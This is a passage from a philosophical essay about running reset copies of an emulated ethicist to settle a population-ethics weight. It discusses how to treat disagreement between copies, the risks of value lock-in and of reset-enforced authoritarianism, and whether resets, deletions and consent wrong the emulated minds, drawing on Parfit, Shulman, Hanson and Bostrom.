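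Compromise makes little sense if there is a fact to find. Arbital gives the example of two physicists, one who believes an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10<sup>−34</sup> grams. Neither would accept a compromise of 9.1 × 10<sup>−31</sup> grams, but they might agree on an experiment. The ethicist's copies have no decisive experiment, but they might agree to drop a view if the copy who held it no longer does after a good night's sleep.

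If there are no such facts, both groups may have reasoned without error. The organisers can then infer from the split that the ethicist's values leave *w* open between roughly 0.2 and 0.9. More runs will estimate this range more precisely but won't narrow it. Somebody has to choose a figure, and the runs give no reason why it should be the organisers.

The organisers cannot tell from the pattern of answers whether they are seeing drift or learning. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist can agree that all humans would reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and still disagree about whether those ideals are true. They can also agree that people would never converge, while the realist still holds that one set of values is true.

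Someone with firm convictions could lose by acting as if there were an answer when there is none, though this may seem the safest course because no outcome would then be a mistake. If the ethicist cares deeply about not creating lives full of suffering, and an accident of her reading leads a later self to stop caring, she has given up something important to her without gaining any truth.

### Voting, talking, waiting and compromising

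The right response depends on why the runs disagree.

| Response | When it helps most | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take a vote | The runs differ because of random slips | The total hides a disagreement with a definite cause, such as reading order |
| Let the runs discuss | Each has found something the others missed | The most persuasive copy wins |
| Widen the evidence | The runs lack facts or experience, or all come from one person | The organisers stop when they like the answer |
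| Postpone the decision | A mistake would be irreversible and the choice can wait | The opportunity passes |
| Choose an option most runs can accept | The choice cannot wait | Every run thinks the option wastes much of what was possible |
| Forbid the troubling line of thought | An argument harms whoever hears it | The argument was correct |

If the split follows reading order, the organisers should skip the vote, give both groups the whole list again, let them talk, and start an emulation of a different philosopher. This would take little calendar time. Postponing the policy itself for a century would be much worse, because most of the living people it might have helped would be dead by then.

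Suppose the government has to decide this year, and the choice is closer than before. It can give ten million living people a good year each, or create 200,000 people with eighty good years each, which is worth 16 million good years times *w*. Creating people is better only if *w* is above 0.625, so the two groups of copies disagree. The government could also spend half of its money on each option. The table gives the value of each choice in millions of good years for living people.

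| Choice | Value if *w* is 0.2 | Value if *w* is 0.9 | Largest possible loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the living | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Create new people | 3.2 | 14.4 | 6.8 |
| Half of each | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.4 |

Neither group thinks half of each policy is best, but this compromise limits the damage if the government has listened to the wrong group. It works because both policies can be carried out in part. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people will eventually agree about what makes the future good, warns that larger choices may not divide so easily. People with different moral views can agree on curing diseases and ending poverty, but later find that the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other.

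Giving extra weight to runs that object strongly is also dangerous. Arbital discusses a bargaining scheme in which each party would have a random chance of becoming dictator if talks failed. If 1% of the population sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell was a hundred times as bad as heaven was good, the other 99% might give up nearly everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive objection to the scheme. A drifted copy of the ethicist could gain similar power over the others if the organisers simply rewarded whoever threatened the worst outcome.

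### Forbidding the argument

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could keep its members away from a troublesome argument, but it could also stop investigating philosophical ideas altogether, or halt technological and social change so that no unfamiliar dilemma arose. Values that its members would reject if they examined them could then last indefinitely, unexamined. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose this.

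The plantation owner's organisers would have had three reasons to think his copy had drifted. The copy's conclusion contradicted the owner's clearly stated belief in property. The original was horrified by an accurate summary. And the result depended on whether a copy had spent a day talking with an enslaved man, although the owner had listed companions as irrelevant. But if the organisers had responded by banning such conversations, every later run would have agreed that slavery was acceptable.

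Enslaved people resisted and campaigned regardless of what their owners chose to read, and Forethought notes that much moral progress came about because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. But some groups can't do this. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign against it. Designers might make digital minds that never complain about servitude. People who don't exist can't protest against their nonexistence, so if the organisers banned the best argument for a high *w*, none of the people it concerned could object.

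Some arguments might be dangerous to hear, and a temporary quarantine is a milder precaution. Several copies could follow the argument in a sealed virtual room and write down their conclusion. A supervisor would read it only if every copy passed a lie detector test while saying they had met nothing harmful. But a copy won over by a bad argument could pass, because she would sincerely believe it did her good. The supervisor would also need people outside the room to examine the argument piece by piece, and a deadline for releasing it or explaining why not.

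Resets make it possible to enforce a ban very thoroughly. Shulman imagined an army, bureaucracy and police staffed with reset copies. They would be "ideologically uniform", and there might be one copy to watch each of the other residents. He warned that such a force could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Governments have often fallen because soldiers or officials helped a rebellion or declined to stop it. Some of those soldiers and officials had learned on the job what their orders did to people. An emulated police officer may learn the same thing every afternoon, but if the government resets the officer every evening, the reset erases the lesson and the officer stays obedient. If the philosophers and the police were all copied from the ethicist's saved state, an error in her judgement would affect the law and be shared by everyone who might otherwise have refused to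 enforce it.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky describes resetting a whole society. Whoever controls the virtual environment of a community of digital people could program it so that if certain things changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant, the environment and its inhabitants would return to an earlier state. He calls this disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last for a very long time. If the server were light-years away, there might be nobody outside to interfere. Used wisely, the same software could ensure that no dictator ever took power or that certain human rights always survived.

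A rule like this applies whatever the reasons for the change. If the environment reset whenever most inhabitants changed their minds about *w*, they might find the same good argument a thousand times and forget it each time. It would be safer to restrict such rules to a few things that people need in order to notice and correct their mistakes, such as free speech and the right to leave. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests an institution that resists all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

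### When every run agrees

Agreement would spare the organisers these choices, but it can also mislead them. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction may leave them far apart.

Suppose the ethicist starts at 0.5, the correct value of *w* is 0.2, and each session moves her estimate up or down by 0.01 at random. After four sessions, separate chains would typically be within about 0.02 of their starting point, so they would agree almost perfectly on a figure that was wrong by about 0.3. Adding more copies would not reveal the error, because their opinions are correlated. After 900 sessions, the typical distance from the start would be 0.3, and the chains would no longer agree.

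If the chains still agreed after 900 sessions, the reason could be a good argument that every chain had found, or it could be the resets, which return the ethicist every forty hours to a morning when she thought *w* was about 0.5. The organisers could test this by running a few chains without resets for some months, or by starting from people who disagree with her. If she moves from 0.5 to 0.2 while someone else moves from 0 to 0.2, that is better evidence of a good argument than two people starting at 0.2 and staying there.

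Even then, the organisers would need to know what changed their minds. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. Under intense pressure from the US government, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Two emulated philosophers who knew which answer would please the organisers could similarly come to agree on it, and in time they might both believe it.

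## Does a reset wrong the deliberator?

To have the ethicist think for a thousand years in forty-hour sessions, the organisers would have to stop her about 219,000 times in one calendar year. If emulations have no experiences, this harms nobody. But in Caviola and Saad's (2025) survey of 67 experts, the median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If they are right, the organisers need to know what each stop does to the ethicist.

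### Losing an hour, a week or ten years

Suppose the organisers pause the ethicist at nine o'clock, remove her memories of the last hour, and let her carry on. She has lost an hour's work, but few people would say she had died. One participant in the 2011 discussion of hourly resets thought a reset was roughly equivalent to this. A perfect removal would leave exactly the file the organisers saved at eight o'clock, and restoring that file is just an easier way to get it.

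Now suppose they start a hundred copies on Monday morning, keep one at the end of the week and delete the other ninety-nine. It is much harder to say whether ninety-nine people have died, because the survivor shares each deleted copy's life up to Monday, but nobody will remember the week each of them lived after that.

Or suppose one copy runs for ten years before the organisers restore the original saved state. By then she has close friends who never knew the original, and perhaps a husband. The woman who wakes up from the saved state recognises none of them. Many people would call this a death, even though someone with her name, face and childhood is still there.

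A pause does none of this, as long as it ends. If the organisers later resume a copy from the moment she stopped, she misses some calendar time, like a patient who wakes from a coma.

### Parfit's letter to himself

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and has an exact replica built on Mars. Anyone who thinks a person survives only if enough of their brain survives would say that he dies. Parfit thinks that what matters are the psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, that normally link a person to her later self. The replica has all of them, so he considers the journey about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is strictly him.

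In another version, the machine leaves Parfit alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. The two are clearly different people, since the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Parfit still argues that his prospect is about as good as survival. In *A Response* (1987), he admits that he would find this hard to believe and says that most people would think the prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death. A copy of the ethicist on Friday evening is in much the same position, because whoever continues her work will have branched off from her on Monday.

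*Reasons and Persons* also describes a real case. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half of it. If he solved a practical problem in that half hour, he would have to write himself a letter, as if to someone else, and leave it where he was bound to see it. He didn't remember writing one, but he once found one under his razor.

The ethicist's handover notes are letters of this kind. If Parfit didn't die each time he took a pill, a session need not end in a death just because the next one begins without any memory of it. The cases do differ, because Parfit's brain kept working all night, whereas the organisers stop the ethicist's program and start it again from an old file. That difference matters if survival requires physical continuity, but anyone who thinks it does must also explain what physical continuity means for software.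 It could mean staying on the same computer or running without a break.

Shulman applies Parfit's view to deletion. He suggests that if psychological similarity is what counts, deleting an emulation and replacing her with a copy made the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing, a comparison he credits to Hanson. He distinguishes an emulation's "copy-descendants", who continue from where she is now, from her "copy-siblings", who share only an ancestor with her. After a reset, the ethicist who wakes up is a copy-sibling of the one who has just stopped. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's psychological relation also holds between siblings, and that this is a problem for his account of survival.

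### What philosophers say

Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers whether someone would survive teletransportation into new matter. According to *Who Are You?*, 36% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. When the survey, with 1,785 participants, repeated the question in 2020, 40% chose death, 35% chose survival, and the rest gave other answers. The difference doesn't show that opinion had changed, because the later survey covered many more departments and its percentages left out people who skipped the question.

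Both surveys probably overstate support for resets, because the replica on Mars remembers everything up to the moment Parfit pressed the button, while the ethicist's successor lacks forty hours of memories.

In 2020, 54% also said that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would die, and 28% said that she would survive. This matters to anyone deciding whether to become an emulation. But the organisers could wrong an emulation even if it is a new person.

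Some people in the 2011 discussion found the hourly design horrifying. One said that the resets amounted to mass murder. Another called the idea hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's life was at stake. On this view, every session contains a woman who has thoughts that nobody else has and can see her own end coming. It does not help her that someone very similar will take her place. If that is right, the organisers kill 219,000 people a year. Someone who gives this view a 1% chance of being right should still count 2,190 expected deaths a year.

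A reset cannot undo what the ethicist felt, whatever the truth about identity. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If the organisers saved her a week after a close friend's death, the chain of sessions would contain a thousand years of fresh grief, although she would never remember more than about nine days of it in any session. The organisers are therefore morally required to save her on a good day, which also helps avoid biased answers.

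### Longer sessions and greater losses

Parfit thinks survival can be partial. How much he values a future person depends on how many direct connections they share and on whether he likes the ways they differ. He would happily let hypnosis remove his laziness and his fear of flying, but he would deeply regret losing his love for particular people.

By this standard, the ethicist loses little when a forty-hour session ends, because nearly everything she cares about is already in the saved state. Deleting ninety-nine copies after a week causes ninety-nine fairly small losses. Ending a copy after ten years could be almost as bad as death, because it destroys friendships and ambitions that exist nowhere else. Longer sessions are therefore worse to end, but they are also more useful because they preserve more understanding.

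But longer sessions also mean fewer endings. The table compares the total loss over a thousand years under different assumptions about how the loss from one ending depends on session length. The last two columns set the total for forty-hour sessions at 1.

| Session length | Endings | Total loss if every ending is one death | Total loss if it grows in proportion to length | Total loss if it grows with the square of length |
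|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty hours | 219,000 | 219,000 deaths | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 1,000 | 1,000 deaths | 1 | 219 |
| Ten years | 100 | 100 deaths | 1 | 2,190 |

If the only loss is forgotten experience, a thousand years of it are lost in total, whatever the session length. The square is a crude way to represent friendships and projects, which take time to build. Someone who counts every ending as a death should prefer long sessions, and someone who cares mostly about friendships and projects should prefer short ones. Organisers who are unsure which view is right cannot avoid the problem by choosing a length in between.

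They could avoid endings by running a single thousand-year session and letting her live on afterwards. But she might still not survive in the sense Parfit cares about. He imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections span only about five hundred years, and says they would have reason not to think of all that time as one undivided life. Even without a deletion, almost nothing of the woman who volunteered might be left by the end of the session.

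### Can she agree in advance?

Shulman's paper is about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some members might consent to deletion because they share Parfit's view. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Shulman expected competition to favour such groups over emulations that cared about themselves.

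Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits without that much devotion. Emulations have an advantage over living people, since copies can agree before they exist to the terms of their lives, including when their lives end. Such contracts would still favour people who accept them peacefully, but would demand much less of them than a superorganism would. Hanson also warned that relying on brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned.

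If Hanson is right, the ethicist does not need to be devoted to the organisers. She could sign a contract before they save her mind state, and every copy would wake remembering that she signed it.

It is less clear that her signature binds the copies. Parfit imagines that he committed a crime before the machine copied him, and that a judge sentences his replica, Backup. Backup protests that he did not exist at the time and never chose to resemble Parfit, and Parfit thinks most of us would side with Backup. A copy of the ethicist could make the same protest about the contract. If her psychological connections to the woman who signed it are enough to bind her, they also make the reset look more like forgetting than dying. On views that treat her as a different person, a reset is most serious and advance consent counts for least, because someone else agreed to her deletion.

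The organisers could ask each copy for her consent when she wakes up. But she wakes at eight o'clock in the same room and the same mood, so she will nearly always give the same answer, and 219,000 agreements would be little more evidence of consent than one. The organisers would learn more by asking in the thirty-ninth hour, when she has something to lose. If she objected in one session out of 200, she would object about 1,100 times over the year, but each reset would produce a woman as willing as before. A living employee who had objected even ten times would remember it, and might complain to someone else or resign.

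The organisers might treat her objection as drift, since her starting self agreed to resets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could veto later changes to it. Such a veto would protect her against corruption, but a copy who wants to go on living also needs some protection against her earlier self.

Bostrom and Shulman say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent is not always enough, particularly if someone has engineered it, or if an unusually compliant individual is copied into a huge exploited underclass. They also object that current AI training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, partly because they often involve "frequent killing and replacement" and offer no release to a mind that comes to want it. Both complaints would apply to a chain of resets with no way out.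 But they do not reject all erasure. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the search.

### Storing, reviving, refusing and recruiting

The organisers could pause a copy and keep her file instead of deleting her. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for today's most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive them and improve their lives, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the budget on it. If one state of the ethicist took up a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), 219,000 states would take up 219 million terabytes, which would be too much to store cheaply even if the organisers kept only the differences between them.

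They also describe saving storage by keeping only the data needed to recompute the final state. For the ethicist, that means the original saved state, plus the files and random numbers that went into each session. But recomputing a session means living through it again. If a second run doubles the experience, reviving a copy from a miserable week would put her through that week twice.

A stored copy whom nobody restarts is no better off than a deleted one, and she could be stolen. A thief could run her in private and do anything to her. Bostrom and Shulman note that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

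The organisers could promise every copy a later life. Fifty years each for 219,000 copies comes to about 11 million years, or 11,000 times the length of the deliberation. A thousand emulations running at once, each at a thousand times human speed, would take 11 calendar years to live them. Also, 219,000 nearly identical women would have a claim to the same home and the same vote. The promise would be much easier to keep with ten-year sessions, because there would be only a hundred copies, and they would have the most to lose from deletion. The promise must not depend on what a copy concludes about *w*, or she would have a reason to please the organisers.

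Another option is to let any copy refuse the reset and carry on living. Someone independent would have to handle the requests, because a copy in a virtual study cannot check whether the organisers keep their word. Each refusal would leave another person who needs computing power indefinitely, and many copies might refuse if refusing guaranteed them a long life.

Refusals could also distort the results. Suppose that sixty copies out of a hundred reach a *w* near 0.9 and forty reach a *w* near 0.2. If half of the sixty come to value further life so much that they leave before reporting, the count becomes thirty to forty and the majority flips. The organisers should therefore collect each copy's answer before asking whether she wants to continue.

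Finally, the organisers could recruit only people whom resets do not trouble. One participant in 2011 suggested someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, and Parfit describes his own view as close to a Buddhist one. If the organisers accepted only philosophers who think they would survive teletransportation, they would turn away nearly two thirds of those in the 2020 survey. Resets might still come to trouble the people they accepted. Parfit said his arguments suppressed his concern for his own future only for a while, and his old belief came back when he forgot the arguments.

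Such recruits might also think differently about ethics. Parfit argued that giving up the ordinary view of personal identity could change people's moral principles and might lead them to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment. People who see less of a boundary between lives may also be more willing to add up good years across them, which would make the repugnant conclusion easier to accept. The organisers would then have hired deliberators who share a bias on the question they are meant to answer. To check for this bias, the organisers could put the same arguments to living philosophers who had refused to take part because of the resets.
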